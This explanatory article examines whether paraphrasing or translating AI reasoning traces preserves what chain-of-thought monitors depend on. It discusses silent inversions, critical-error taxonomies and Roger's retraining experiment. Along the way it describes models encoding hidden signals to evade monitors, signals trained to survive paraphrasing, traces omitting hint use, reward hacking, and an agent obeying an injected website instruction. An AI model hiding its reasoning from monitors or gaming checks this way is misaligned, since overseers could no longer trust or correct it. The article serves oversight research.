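# Does paraphrasing or translating model reasoning preserve the meaning overseers depend on?

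## Why overseers paraphrase or translate model reasoning

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes while working towards an answer. A model asked to repair a program may write pages about what the failing test checks, which files look relevant and which fixes did not work before it changes any code. The people responsible for the model, its overseers, want a monitor to read those pages for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on the test or deceive the user. The monitor can be a person when there are few cases, but for a widely used product it has to be another language model.

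Sometimes another model, the rewriter, paraphrases or translates a model's reasoning trace before the monitor reads it. Paraphrasing is meant to remove anything concealed in the trace's wording, and translation lets the monitor read it. Overseers then judge the model by a text it did not write, so their judgement depends on how accurately the rewriter preserves the meaning.

### Why traces are worth reading

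Developers train reasoning models to write a trace before answering, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen the traces that led to good answers. This training does not guarantee that a trace is honest, but Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, gives a mechanical reason to expect it to be informative. A transformer, the design behind current language models, can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps for each word or word fragment it produces. To work through a longer chain of steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The trace for a hard task therefore tends to include some of these results.

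OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations, across 24 test environments, of how well a monitor could predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it had gamed its grading or used a planted hint. In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's reasoning trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. In one exception, a task about sycophancy (where a model changes its answer to please the user), the traces helped monitors very little.

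Schulz wants to base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, on a model's written reasoning. Evaluators would first show that the model cannot do the dangerous thing without writing out its reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch that reasoning. A trace with no dangerous plan in it would then be evidence that the model had no such plan, which is a strong inference to draw from a text, and a stronger one if the text has been rewritten.

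Even an unaltered reasoning trace can mislead overseers. Anthropic gave two reasoning models hints about the right answer and checked whether their traces mentioned using them. In some cases, they did not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, placed that model among the most capable the company had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning and at finishing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Paraphrasing or translating a trace can at best preserve what it contains, so it cannot restore important reasoning that the trace left out.

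### What rewriting is for

The oldest of the three uses is removing hidden signals. A hidden signal is information in a text that its author can use but an ordinary reader does not see. If a model could leave such signals for itself, it could do part of its reasoning without the monitor noticing. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, showed that this is possible in a toy setting. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 2,000 demonstrations to encode one intermediate step in innocuous-looking text, and the trained model matched its answers to users' political views more accurately than a version that answered directly. In two of six training runs, the model failed to learn the encoding reliably.

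To remove hidden signals, Roger and Greenblatt had a second model reword the text. In most of their experiments they chose a weaker model, with GPT-3.5-Turbo rewriting text by GPT-4, because a rewriter that cannot read a hidden signal is less likely to carry it across. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited the best concealment schemes they could build to about 3 bits per kilobyte on average, enough to distinguish eight possibilities. They measured this on model-written text, both general answers and worked maths problems. They also required that paraphrasing preserve the useful meaning, but they checked this indirectly. GPT-4 compared the text with a reference answer before and after rewording, and on the maths problems it judged the apparent quality of the reasoning and ignored whether the final answer was right. Such a comparison would detect a drop in quality but might miss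 a single sentence whose meaning had been reversed.

It is unclear how pressing the danger is. Schulz noted in October 2025 that no one had shown current models hiding their reasoning to a significant degree without being specifically instructed or trained to do so. Overseers can therefore also use rewriting to test for hidden signals. If a model does just as well when its reasoning has been reworded, it probably was not relying on them. In Anthropic's version of this test, researchers retrained a model on paraphrased traces and compared it with one trained on the originals.

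Rewriting also serves plain legibility. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, offer a precise way to put the problem. They measure the usable information in a text, for a given kind of reader and a given task, as a difference between two scores:

usable information = best expected score with the text − best expected score without it

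A trace in French may contain plenty of information that a reader who knows only English can't use. Translation aims to make that information usable without changing its meaning. Overseers need it when a model reasons in a language that the monitor reads badly or not at all, and they may also need it when the reasoning is in no human language. Schulz points to evaluations of OpenAI's o3 in which the traces used ordinary words in non-standard ways, close to a private dialect, and to experimental designs in which models pass numerical states back to themselves instead of words. Developers can prevent some of these problems by training for legibility, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded its models for keeping to one language in their traces.

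Anwar and colleagues describe a hidden signal as a gap in which the model gets more usable information out of its trace than an equally capable outsider does. A paraphrase can close the gap by taking information away from the model or by giving it to the outsider. They trained a small paraphraser to do the second on a simple task, tracking which way up a coin lies after a series of flips. Another model had learned to write the traces in code words. The reward favoured a narrow gap and penalised any paraphrase that changed the model's answer. The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the traces readable, which a paraphraser trained without the gap in its reward did not do. Garbled meaning would soon have been noticed on this task because it has two outcomes and a known right answer, but most reasoning that overseers care about can't be checked this way.

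### Changing the form and keeping the meaning

Whenever overseers have model reasoning rewritten, they ask the rewriter to change the wording but keep the meaning, and these goals conflict because meaning depends on wording. In the more aggressive of the two paraphrasing prompts they tested, Anwar and colleagues tell the model to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the semantic content. A translator has even less choice about form because it must replace every word. A rewriter told to recast sentences will turn "do not leave the test out" into "be sure to run the test", which is correct, but it could lose a negative each time it makes a change like this.

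Suppose a coding model writes "I should not skip the test", and the rewriter turns this into "I should skip the test". The new sentence is grammatical and sounds like something a model might write. A silent inversion is a rewriting error like this one, which reverses a statement's meaning but leaves fluent text with no visible sign of the error.

Other rewriting errors are less of a problem because a garbled or untranslated sentence prompts the reader to check the original. A reader who sees "I should skip the test" has no reason to check, and a monitor that needed the translation could not understand much of the original anyway.

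The conflict limits both what paraphrasing can achieve and what it can damage. Careful rewording cannot remove a signal carried by the meaning itself, because any faithful paraphrase preserves that meaning.

### Two places for a rewriter

What a silent inversion does depends on who reads the rewritten text next.

A model can be made to continue from a rewritten version of its own reasoning, or a developer can train a model on rewritten traces. In the first case, the coding model in the example above would continue from a plan to skip the test. The contradiction with its earlier reasoning may lead it to correct course. It may also skip the test, in which case the misbehaviour is real and the rewriter caused it. A monitor reading the same text would see a plan to skip the test followed by a skipped test, with no evidence that the rewriter was responsible.

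Alternatively, the rewriter can work on a copy that only the monitor reads, while the model continues from its original words. If the model writes "I should not skip the test" and the copy loses the "not", the model runs the test but the monitor reports a plan to cheat. This false alarm wastes an investigator's time. The opposite error is worse. If the model writes "I should skip the test" and the copy gains a "not", the monitor passes a model that is about to cheat. Both errors mislead the overseer without changing what the model does.

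Where overseers place the rewriter depends largely on its purpose. To stop a model from using hidden signals in its reasoning, they have to put the rewriter in the model's path, because paraphrasing a monitor's copy leaves the original unchanged. A retraining test also gives rewritten text to a model. Translating reasoning to make it legible requires only a copy, as does summarising it. Some readers of model reasoning already get summaries without asking for them. According to Anthropic documentation quoted in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, the company's API returned a summary of the full reasoning for Claude 4 models.

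### The case for paraphrasing during training

Schulz's roadmap contains the fullest argument for paraphrasing a model's reasoning during training. The paraphraser is a separate language model that the developer does not update. It rewrites the reasoning before the trained model continues it or gives its answer. If the trained model drifts into a private language, the paraphraser will fail to interpret it and will lose content, so the answers get worse and the reward falls. Training then pushes the model back towards language that the paraphraser can interpret. Paraphrasing may also disrupt hidden signals, if it keeps the apparent meaning but changes the details that carried them.

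Paraphrasing a model's reasoning during training can discourage obscure writing, because the model earns less reward when the paraphrase loses its meaning. But the reward doesn't distinguish the paraphraser's errors from the model's, so a model that wrote a clear "not" that the paraphraser dropped gets the same penalty as one that wrote gibberish. If such errors are rare and random, they probably only add noise to the training. If the paraphraser regularly mishandles a certain construction, the model should learn to avoid it, which could even help, though nobody intended it.

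Schulz also warns that a model trained with a paraphraser may learn signals that survive paraphrasing. Earlier experiments that trained pairs of models against a paraphraser found that enough training pressure could produce such signals. As a precaution, Schulz suggests training without the paraphraser and switching it on only when the model is in use. If performance holds up, that gives some confidence that the model is not relying on hidden signals. If training without a paraphraser does produce hidden signals, developers could instead train with one paraphraser and deploy with another that is as different as possible, in the hope that signals fitted to the first will not get past the second. Schulz acknowledges that few such techniques have been tested empirically. Developers would also have to weigh any gain in legibility against slower training or weaker models.

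No task depends on a copy made only for a monitor, so a mistranslation in it doesn't lower the model's reward, and overseers lose even that crude sign of an error. Schulz sees advantages in this separation because the translator can run only when the stakes justify it and the reasoning model has less control over how its reasoning will read. But the roadmap lists as an open problem how to ensure that such a translator represents the reasoning faithfully and does not produce "plausible but inaccurate interpretations".

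Schulz's proposed training method for the translator tries to restore some feedback. The translator sees the question, the original trace and the answer, and writes a new trace. An earlier version of the model, which developers trust not to hide its reasoning, then scores how likely it would have been to write that trace followed by that answer. A translation that argues for a different answer gets a low score. Schulz concedes that the score may still fail to capture the original reasoning. Silent inversion is one way this could happen. Reversing a sentence should lower the translator's score if the reversed sentence points to a different answer. But "I should not skip the test" may have no bearing on the answer, since the repaired program can look the same either way. Reversing it may therefore not lower the score, even though it is the sentence the monitor most needs to read correctly.

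## Deciding which meaning must survive

A reasoning trace can run to thousands of words, most of which don't affect the monitor's verdict. A rewriter can muddle an aside about variable names without doing harm. A sentence is decisive if reversing it would change the verdict. "I should not skip the test" is decisive for a monitor that looks for cheating, but not for one that looks for leaked passwords. Overseers therefore have to list what the verdict depends on before they can judge whether a rewrite has succeeded.

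A sentence that reveals misbehaviour can be very short. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) includes the examples "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", both from misbehaving models. From the second, a monitor can learn who is acting, that the act is under way, and where the order came from. The transfer is misbehaviour because the order came from the website, so the model has obeyed an instruction planted in material it was reading. If a rewriter replaced "website" with "user", the sentence would describe a model doing its job.

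A sentence in the trace can be less decisive than it looks when other evidence supports the same verdict. In a case from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a model had to restate a mathematical claim in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and wrote an easier claim instead. The monitor marked the result as unfaithful, partly because the model had written in its reasoning that the simplification "significantly distorts" the original. A rewriter that softened this to "slightly simplifies" would have removed that evidence. But the monitor had also found that the model used a specific value where the original claim was general, so it might have reached the same verdict anyway.

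### Starting from the monitor's question

The monitor's instructions are the best guide to which meanings must survive. Several research groups have asked a language model to judge whether another model's text shows that the model knows it is being tested, because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching. The groups' instructions differ enough that the same error can make one verdict wrong without affecting another.

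The judge in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives a yes or no answer on whether the reasoning shows awareness of being tested, based on meaning rather than keywords. If the answer is yes, the judge also decides whether the model thinks the test is about safety or capability, and the researchers count only the safety cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a scale that starts at 0 for no awareness. A text scores 2 if the model clearly recognises that it may be in a test, and gets the top score if the model changes its answer because of this. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7 that accounts for confidence, so "this is likely a test" scores 6 and "this might be a test" scores lower.

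Suppose a trace reads "This might be a safety test, so I'll refuse." If the rewriter drops "so I'll refuse", the trace loses its top score on the scale for changed answers, but the other two verdicts probably don't change. If "might be" becomes "is likely to be", the 1-to-7 score goes up. If "safety test" becomes "skills test", the trace no longer counts as a safety case. Dropping or adding a "not" would damage all three verdicts.

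If the instructions don't make clear which sentences are decisive, overseers can take a few traces, reverse the meaning of one sentence at a time by hand, and rerun the monitor.

### Seven features to list

Seven features of meaning cover most of what can change the verdict of a monitor that looks for misbehaviour. The example sentences below are invented, and each damaged version reads as smoothly as its original.

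| What must survive | Original | Damaged rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | I have not touched the grading script. | I have touched the grading script. |
| Who acts | The user deleted the logs. | I deleted the logs. |
| Considered or decided | I could hard-code the expected output. | I'll hard-code the expected output. |
| Permission and obligation | I must not contact the client. | I don't have to contact the client. |
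| Conditions | I'll delete the backups if the user agrees. | I'll delete the backups, since the user agrees. |
| Degree of doubt | This might be a test. | This is a test. |
| Numbers and units | I'll wait 30 minutes for approval. | I'll wait 30 seconds for approval. |

Only the first of these is a plain loss of polarity (whether a statement affirms or denies something), but the others can mislead a monitor just as badly. A model working on a hard problem often writes down options that it later rejects, and a monitor has to distinguish these from plans. A rewriter that tidies hesitant prose could make an option look like a plan by dropping a single "could".

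Mistranslating permission and obligation is a known risk, because languages differ in how negatives combine with verbs like "must". The German "ich muss nicht" looks like "I must not" but means "I don't have to". A translator that made this mistake would turn a model's remark that a step was optional into a prohibition. If the model then took that step, it would appear to the monitor to be breaking a rule that never existed.

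A paraphrase can copy a number correctly and still change its meaning. One of the paraphrasers that Anwar and colleagues tested kept the figure of $18,742 but changed the applicant's expenses from annual to monthly.

### What translation researchers count as critical

Machine translation has an established list to compare with this one. In 2021, WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, ran a shared task in which teams competed to detect critical errors, which change meaning in a way that could mislead or harm a reader. Three professional translators labelled each of 10,000 translations of English sentences into Chinese, Japanese, Czech and German. The English sentences came from Wikipedia comments, so the results don't cover model reasoning.

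Specia, in *Critical error categories and examples*, gives the definitions that the translators worked from. There were five categories:

- toxicity that the translation adds, removes or changes
- a new risk to health or safety
- a wrong or missing name
- a reversal of sentiment or negation
- a wrong number, date, time or unit

The reversal category is the closest to silent inversion. In one example, "I never wrote this article, I just edited it" becomes "I never wrote this article, I never edited it". In another, a complaint about someone "reverting my edits" becomes one about "bringing back my edits", which reverses the meaning without adding or removing a negative word. Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, found that Google Translate, Bing and Systran all made this mistake in Arabic. Coding models have reason to write about reverting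 changes, so the same mistake could easily appear in a translated trace.

In the same category, Specia counts a change in degree of doubt, such as from "possibly" to "with certainty", as an error. The treatment of numbers also fits a monitor's needs. Changing 20 kilometres to 20 miles is a critical error, but changing 0 Celsius to 32 Fahrenheit is fine because the value was converted with the unit.

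The five categories cover the other features on the monitor's list less well. They cover conditions only incidentally. Translators were to mark the change from "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" to "You will catch the coronavirus" as a safety risk, but a dropped condition that created no such risk would have had no obvious category. No category covers the difference between considering an act and deciding on it, or between "may" and "must". The categories cover who acts only when the actor has a name.

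Al Sharou and Specia partly filled these gaps by adding a category for wrong instructions, which includes changed pronouns, and a catch-all that includes putting the object of a sentence where the subject should be. Google Translate had turned "Can anyone help?" into "Can I help you?" in Arabic. Sentences without a pronoun were especially prone to this kind of error. A commenter wrote "will find the time to look into it", meaning "I will", and all three systems produced "you will". A trace written in clipped notes ("will edit the test file") could easily be mistranslated the same way, and it would then look to the monitor as if the model was leaving the edit to someone else.

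The translation list also suggests adding names to the monitor's list. Names matter a good deal when a model can act on files and accounts, because "staging database" and "production database" can both sound plausible in the same sentence, but only the staging database is safe to delete. Toxicity matters less, unless the monitor is looking for threats or abuse.

Specia's counterexamples show which changes the translators were to accept. A translation that turns "I never said this" into "I did not say this" passes, because it weakens the negation but keeps the main meaning. That is sensible for a reader of Wikipedia comments but may not be for a monitor, because "I never opened the answer file" covers a whole session and "I did not open the answer file" might cover one step. The guidelines also treat a change from "my page" to "the page" as minor. In a trace, a similar change from "I'll edit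 my copy of the settings" to "I'll edit the settings" could make a harmless experiment look like a change to a live system.

The categories are a useful starting point, but "critical" has no fixed meaning for overseers to adopt. The 2021 translators did not agree well about which errors were critical, and WMT changed both the subject matter and the annotations for the following year's task.

To find out why, Al Sharou and Specia had the three commercial systems translate 100 sentences from the 2021 data into Chinese, Italian and Arabic, and had three translators per language check the output for critical errors. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Average kappa for whether a sentence contained any critical error was 0.83 for Chinese, 0.75 for Italian and 0.71 for Arabic. For the type of error, it fell to 0.62, 0.55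 and 0.42. These figures may overstate agreement, since the researchers chose the sentences by hand and suspected two of the Chinese translators of working together.

Training seems to have helped. In Italian, the translator who attended a training session and the one who asked for clarification agreed at 0.91, but their agreement with a third, who had only the written guidelines, was 0.70 and 0.65. Some disagreements arose because a translation read fluently and the annotator, a professional whose job was to find errors, never checked the source. A monitor with only the rewritten trace can't check it. The practical lesson for anyone writing a list of features is to include examples of what passes and what fails, and to have two people apply the list to the same traces before relying on it.

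### Measuring what a rewrite loses

A list tells overseers what to look for but not how much damage a rewriter does overall. For that they can use Anwar and colleagues' usable information, the gain in a reader's best score from seeing a text. In symbols:

I(Z → Y | X) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

Y is the true answer to the monitor's question, such as whether the model cheated. X is what the monitor has without the trace, such as the task and the model's actions. Z is the trace. The vertical bar means "given", so U(Y | X) is the best average score a reader can get from X alone, and U(Y | X, Z) is the best from X and Z together. The difference between these scores is I(Z → Y | X), the information about Y that the reader can use from Z.

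U depends on two choices. The first is the class of readers, written V in the full notation, which might contain every way of prompting a certain model. The second is a scoring rule u(y, c), which gives the score for answer c when the truth is y. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, U is accuracy. Overseers who worry more about missed misbehaviour than false alarms can choose a rule that penalises misses more heavily.

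This gives a definition of preservation that depends on the task. A rewrite, written Z′, preserves the meaning of Z for a given question if a reader answers that question as well from Z′ as from Z. Rewriting loss is then the gain from the original minus the gain from the rewrite:

rewriting loss = I(Z → Y | X) − I(Z′ → Y | X)

This use of the measure is an extension proposed here and does not come from Anwar and colleagues.

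If a monitor is right 60% of the time without the trace, 85% with the original and 80% with the rewrite, the original adds 25 percentage points and the rewrite adds 20. The rewrite therefore loses 5 points, or a fifth of the gain. That fraction reflects what overseers care about better than the 5-point drop in accuracy, which sounds milder, because the monitor would have been right 60% of the time with no trace at all.

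That fifth is a net figure, so overseers should count both the verdicts the rewriter makes wrong and the ones it corrects. Over 1,000 traces, the monitor gets 50 fewer right, but the rewriter might have made 50 wrong and corrected none, or made 90 wrong and corrected 40 by clarifying muddled passages.

Because of silent inversions, it is safer to put the monitor's measured accuracy into the formula than to use the best reader in the class, as the original definition does. If a rewriter reversed every decisive sentence, a reader who knew this could flip every answer, so the original measure would show no loss. A monitor that didn't know would be wrong almost every time it trusted the trace. The original definition also assumes that readers can ignore an unhelpful text, so usable information never falls below zero. But a real monitor can do worse with a misleading rewrite than with no trace,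 so it is safer to let the result go negative. If the rewrite in the example had brought accuracy down to 50%, the loss would be 35 points, more than the original trace was worth.

Rewriting loss can also be negative. In classical information theory, processing a text can't add information about anything, but it can add usable information by making the text easier to read. Suppose a monitor that reads French badly scores 62% with a French trace and 80% with an English translation. The loss is minus 18 points, which shows that the translation helped this monitor but is little evidence of its accuracy. A monitor that reads French well might have scored 85% with the original, and overseers need to compare the translation with that baseline to judge the translator's accuracy.

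For the same reason, losses measured with different monitors aren't comparable. In one of Anwar and colleagues' experiments on school maths problems, reading the same original reasoning raised a small model's score by 78 points, from 15% to 93%, and a larger model's by 60 points, from 32% to 92%.

### The garbled-words test

How much a damaged text loses also depends on the question asked of it, as Anwar and colleagues demonstrate. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write reasoning for school maths problems from GSM8K and for a selection of harder multiple-choice questions in maths, business, chemistry and physics from MMLU-Pro. They chose about half of the traces at random and added an opening sentence in which the model remarks that it is being evaluated. They then garbled a growing share of the words with a simple letter substitution and left the numerals readable.

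The same model read each damaged trace and answered two questions: what is the answer to the problem, and does the trace mention evaluation or testing? Guessing would be right half the time on the second question.

| Share of words garbled | GSM8K: answer | GSM8K: evaluation | MMLU-Pro: answer | MMLU-Pro: evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 95% | 70% | 87% |
| 10% | 91% | 88% | 69% | 81% |
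| 20% | 91% | 79% | 70% | 74% |
| 50% | 91% | 59% | 70% | 57% |
| All | 90% | 50% | 68% | 49% |

When every word was garbled, the reader could still predict the answer almost as well as before, but it could no longer tell whether the model had mentioned being evaluated. Measured by rewriting loss, the maths traces lost about 2% of their value for predicting the answer and all of their value for detecting mentions of evaluation. Garbling only a fifth of the words removed over a third of the value for detecting those mentions, and a check on answers would have shown no change.

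The difference comes from the numerals. In a separate run, the researchers spelled out the numbers in words and garbled those too, and accuracy on the maths problems fell to 28%. The reader scored 32% with no trace at all, so the garbled text lowered its accuracy. The researchers count the text's usable information as zero because they assume a reader can ignore it.

Garbling is much cruder damage than paraphrase or translation would do, and any person would notice it. The inserted sentences were also stock phrases at the start of the trace, so the test can't be used to predict how much a real rewriter would lose. Like a garbled trace, though, a rewritten one can keep everything needed to answer one question and nothing needed to answer another. Anwar and colleagues recommend that auditors use a set of questions matched to specific threats. Rewriting loss should likewise be measured separately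 for each verdict the monitor has to give.

The wording of those questions matters too. The reader in this test only had to say whether the trace mentioned evaluation. If a rewriter had changed "I am being tested here" to "I am not being tested here", the reader would still have correctly answered yes, and the measured loss would have been zero. To detect such reversals, overseers have to ask a question whose answer changes when the sentence is reversed, such as whether the model believes it is in a test.

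## Checking a paraphrase by whether the model still solves the task

The most common way to check a paraphrase of a model's reasoning is to make a model use it and see whether the model still gets the right answers. A program can mark answers to maths problems, so nobody has to read the traces, and the score would fall if the rewriter garbled every calculation. But as the garbled-words test showed, a damaged text can keep everything needed for the answer and still lose what a monitor is looking for.

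### Early results

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt tested whether using paraphrasing to remove hidden signals also made the text worse. They used 256 open-ended instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset and 254 maths questions from AQUA-RAT. They scored each model by how often GPT-4 preferred its answer to the reference answer.

On AQUA-RAT, paraphrasing with GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered the score very little compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker model. On AlpacaEval, it lowered the score by 8%. Both results measure quality as judged by GPT-4, not accuracy. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that paraphrasing works well only for some kinds of text.

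They also checked that the paraphraser was using the original reasoning rather than answering the question itself. On AQUA-RAT, they compared paraphrasing with deleting GPT-4's reasoning, replacing it with a fixed stock passage, and having GPT-3.5-Turbo write new reasoning with GPT-4's answer as a hint. A paraphraser that saw both the question and the reasoning did better than all three and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage.

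That paraphraser was told to keep only the information relevant to answering the question. A remark such as "this looks like a test of my honesty" is irrelevant to an algebra problem, so deleting it would comply with the instructions, and GPT-4 would probably not have marked the paraphrase down for the omission.

### Retraining a model on paraphrased traces

In 2025, Roger applied the idea to a commercial reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted correct answers instead of asking a model to judge quality. The experiment had four steps:

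1. Roger took 10,000 maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, choosing ones that had reached the right answer.
2. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them.
3. Roger trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model (the model before its later training as an assistant) to write like the paraphrased traces, and another to write like the originals. Both copies also learned to give the final answers.
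4. Each copy made 1,500 attempts at problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

The two copies' accuracy was very close. If the wording of the original traces had carried useful information, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse, so Roger concluded that hidden signals played no significant role in the model's performance on MATH.

The copies needed the reasoning to do well, since others that Roger trained to leave the trace empty or to fill it by counting from 1 to 3,000 did badly. The retraining might also have been too brief for either copy to learn a hidden scheme, in which case the two would have scored the same whether or not one existed. Roger replied that the copy trained on the originals can't have missed much, because it performed nearly as well as the model that had written them.

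Roger also estimated how much hidden reasoning the small remaining gap could conceal:

largest possible contribution = gap in accuracy ÷ share of hidden signals that paraphrasing disrupts

Judging by the samples, Roger would have been very surprised if paraphrasing had disrupted less than a fifth. Dividing the gap by a fifth gave about 7 percentage points, so the gap itself must have been about 1.4 points. Removing the reasoning lowered performance by more than 50 points. Roger called this a rough sketch and said that a gap of about 5 points on a future model would be very concerning.

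Roger acknowledged other weaknesses in the experiment. Some hidden signals might survive paraphrasing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not an ideal paraphraser for a closely related model, but the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku was very reluctant to paraphrase long texts. The model also had plenty of room to reason, and Roger thought the experiment was worth repeating with tighter limits. Roger was more worried about reasoning that misleads through its meaning, which paraphrasing would not remove.

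### How much damage the check could miss

Roger's experiment was about hidden signals, and its statistics alone limit how well it can show that the paraphraser preserved the meaning. Roger put the standard error of each accuracy figure at about 1 percentage point. If the two figures were independent, a difference of nearly 3 points, or about 40 answers in 1,500, could be chance. Both figures come from the same questions, which narrows the margin somewhat. Reversed statements could still go unnoticed if they spoiled only a few answers, and any number of them would go unnoticed if they spoiled none.

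The result also excludes some of the worst paraphrases. In roughly a tenth of cases, the paraphrase was more than 25% shorter or longer than the original, and Roger removed both versions from the comparison. That is sensible in an experiment on hidden signals, because skipping whole passages would put one version at a disadvantage. But an overseer who has to monitor every trace can't discard a tenth of them, and a length check wouldn't detect a missing "not" in a thousand-word trace.

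In a second version of the experiment, Roger cut the traces into pieces before paraphrasing them and used a slightly different prompt. Accuracy was slightly worse, but Roger had not applied the length filter to these paraphrases, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the paraphrasing.

A side experiment gives a better idea of how much damage to meaning the check can miss. Roger deleted words from the traces at random and trained a weaker base model on the rest. Deleting 20% of the words hurt performance badly, but deleting 5% reduced it only slightly. Deleting 5% at random removes about one "not" in twenty, so the training text must have contained many sentences that had lost their negative, along with other damage. The model still did nearly as well, even though a monitor that misread one denial in twenty would be a poor one.

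### Paraphrasing while the model works

Retraining a model on paraphrased traces tests the paraphrases only indirectly. When the retrained copy attempts the benchmark, it writes its own traces without the paraphraser. A low score would not show which paraphrase was at fault.

A more direct version of the test would pause the model after each paragraph, replace the paragraph with a paraphrase, and let the model continue. This is closer to what happens when overseers have the model continue from rewritten reasoning, because a paraphrase that reversed a statement's meaning could affect the rest of the reasoning. Roger tried it briefly, and accuracy fell. But asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%.

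A drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the paraphraser lost anything. An unfamiliar format can distract a model, and so can a trace that doesn't read like its own. The model also tends to copy the paraphrase's style in its next paragraph, which the paraphraser then rewrites, so the text may degrade a little with each round. One remedy Roger proposed was to train the model on reasoning already divided into blocks, so that it would know the format before paraphrasing began. At the least, the direct version needs a comparison run with the same blocks and no paraphrasing.

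### A correct result that the paraphrase calls wrong

Roger published a few of the original traces beside their paraphrases but drew no conclusions from them about reversed meaning. The following interpretation of those examples is therefore not a finding of the experiment.

One problem is to find csc 330°, which is 1 divided by the sine of 330°. The sine is −½, so the answer is −2. The model reaches this answer in a few lines and then starts checking its work. The table compares four moments in the original trace with two paraphrases, one of the whole trace at once and one done in pieces.

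| Moment | Original | Whole trace paraphrased | Paraphrased in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the sine of 30° | "I know that" it equals ½ | It is "about" ½ | It is ½ |
| First check of −2 | "Actually, let me double-check this." | "Let's verify this result." | "Let's verify this result." |
| Second check of −2 | "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." | "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation." | "Let's double-check this computation." |
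| Starting again | "I think I made an error" | "This is wrong." Then: "there might be an error" | "This is wrong. Let's start over from the beginning." |

At the second check, the model has a correct result and has decided to look at it again. The paraphrase of the whole trace turns this doubt into a statement that the result is wrong. That statement reads naturally, and the only clue to the error is that the paraphrase then continues with a double-check of the rejected result, which is easy to mistake for a model thinking aloud.

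When the model starts again, it does suspect an error, though there isn't one. The paraphrase first overstates this suspicion ("This is wrong") and then slightly understates it ("there might be an error"). The version paraphrased in pieces preserves the doubt at the second check but turns it into a denial here. The paraphrase of the whole trace also presents the sine of 30° as approximate, though it is exactly ½.

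The same pattern appears in another example, where the model is looking for the fourth corner of a rectangle and decides that it was "making this too complicated". The paraphrase changes this to "This is wrong." The model had just listed two ways the known corners might form the sides, and one of them was correct.

The denials probably came from the paraphraser's instructions and not from a failure to understand the text. Roger told it to follow certain standardisation rules, and the samples repeat stock phrases such as "This is wrong. Let's try something different" and labels such as "Doing substitution". One paraphrase contains "This doesn't help with X", although the problem has no X. The prompt seems to have supplied a template that the paraphraser left unfilled.

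Standard phrases suit Roger's purpose because a model can't hide a signal in its choice of words if every hesitation is paraphrased the same way. But they also remove the distinction between hesitating, changing approach and finding a mistake. If a rule caused the denials, the paraphraser could produce one almost every time a model pauses to check itself, which reasoning models do often.

This difference could change a monitor's judgment about whether a model gave an answer it believed to be false. Suppose the model in this example ends by answering −2. In the original, it checks its work several times and gives the answer it kept reaching, but in the paraphrase it twice calls −2 wrong before giving it as the answer.

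### Why accuracy can hold while statements change

The answer to a maths problem depends mainly on the calculations, which the paraphraser did not change. The line giving the result as −2 appears three times in the paraphrased trace. A model trained on that trace can learn the method from the equations, whatever the sentences between them say about whether the method worked.

Roger also selected training traces with correct answers, so a paraphrase that wrongly rejected a result would often lead back to that same result. A model trained on thousands of these paraphrases can learn to use "This is wrong" as a cue to try again, much as the original model used "hang on", but a monitor that sees the phrase for the first time will take it literally.

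The retrained copy's own attempt at csc 330° shows a sign of this. The copy correctly finds that the sine is −½, writes "This is wrong", finds the same value again, and writes "This is wrong" again. The second time, it adds a false reason, that the cosine ought to be negative at that angle. The copy seems to have learned from the paraphrases to deny correct results. We can't tell from one trace how common this habit was, but it barely affected average accuracy.

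Training can also tolerate some mistakes in the reasoning traces. One hypothesis in *Shape of Thought*, a study of what makes good training data for reasoning, is that traces with wrong answers are often only partly flawed, so a model can still learn from the valid steps. The researchers tested this by training models on increasingly flawed traces. They also found that paraphrasing human-written traces with a language model improved the performance of models trained on them. They attribute the gain to style, since the paraphrases were closer to what the trained model would write itself.

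A paraphraser could therefore help a model learn by improving the style and hurt it by changing the content, and accuracy would show only the net effect. Any such gain was probably smaller in Roger's experiment, because the original traces already came from a model. Roger worried more that an unusual style would make the paraphrases harder to learn from, and told the paraphraser to keep to common formats.

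The choice of task matters most. Roger looked for hidden signals in maths because written reasoning improves answers there more than almost anywhere else, and because AI companies do a lot of reinforcement learning on it. Those are good reasons, but a maths trace rarely mentions permission, users, files or the chance of being caught, so a paraphraser has few opportunities to reverse the kind of statement a monitor needs. Coding traces do contain such statements, for example "I should not skip the test", but reversing one may leave the program unchanged.

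Overseers can test how much their version of the check misses by reversing statements in a batch of paraphrases, leaving the calculations unchanged, and running the check again. If accuracy doesn't change, a good score on the ordinary paraphrases is no evidence that those statements kept their meaning.

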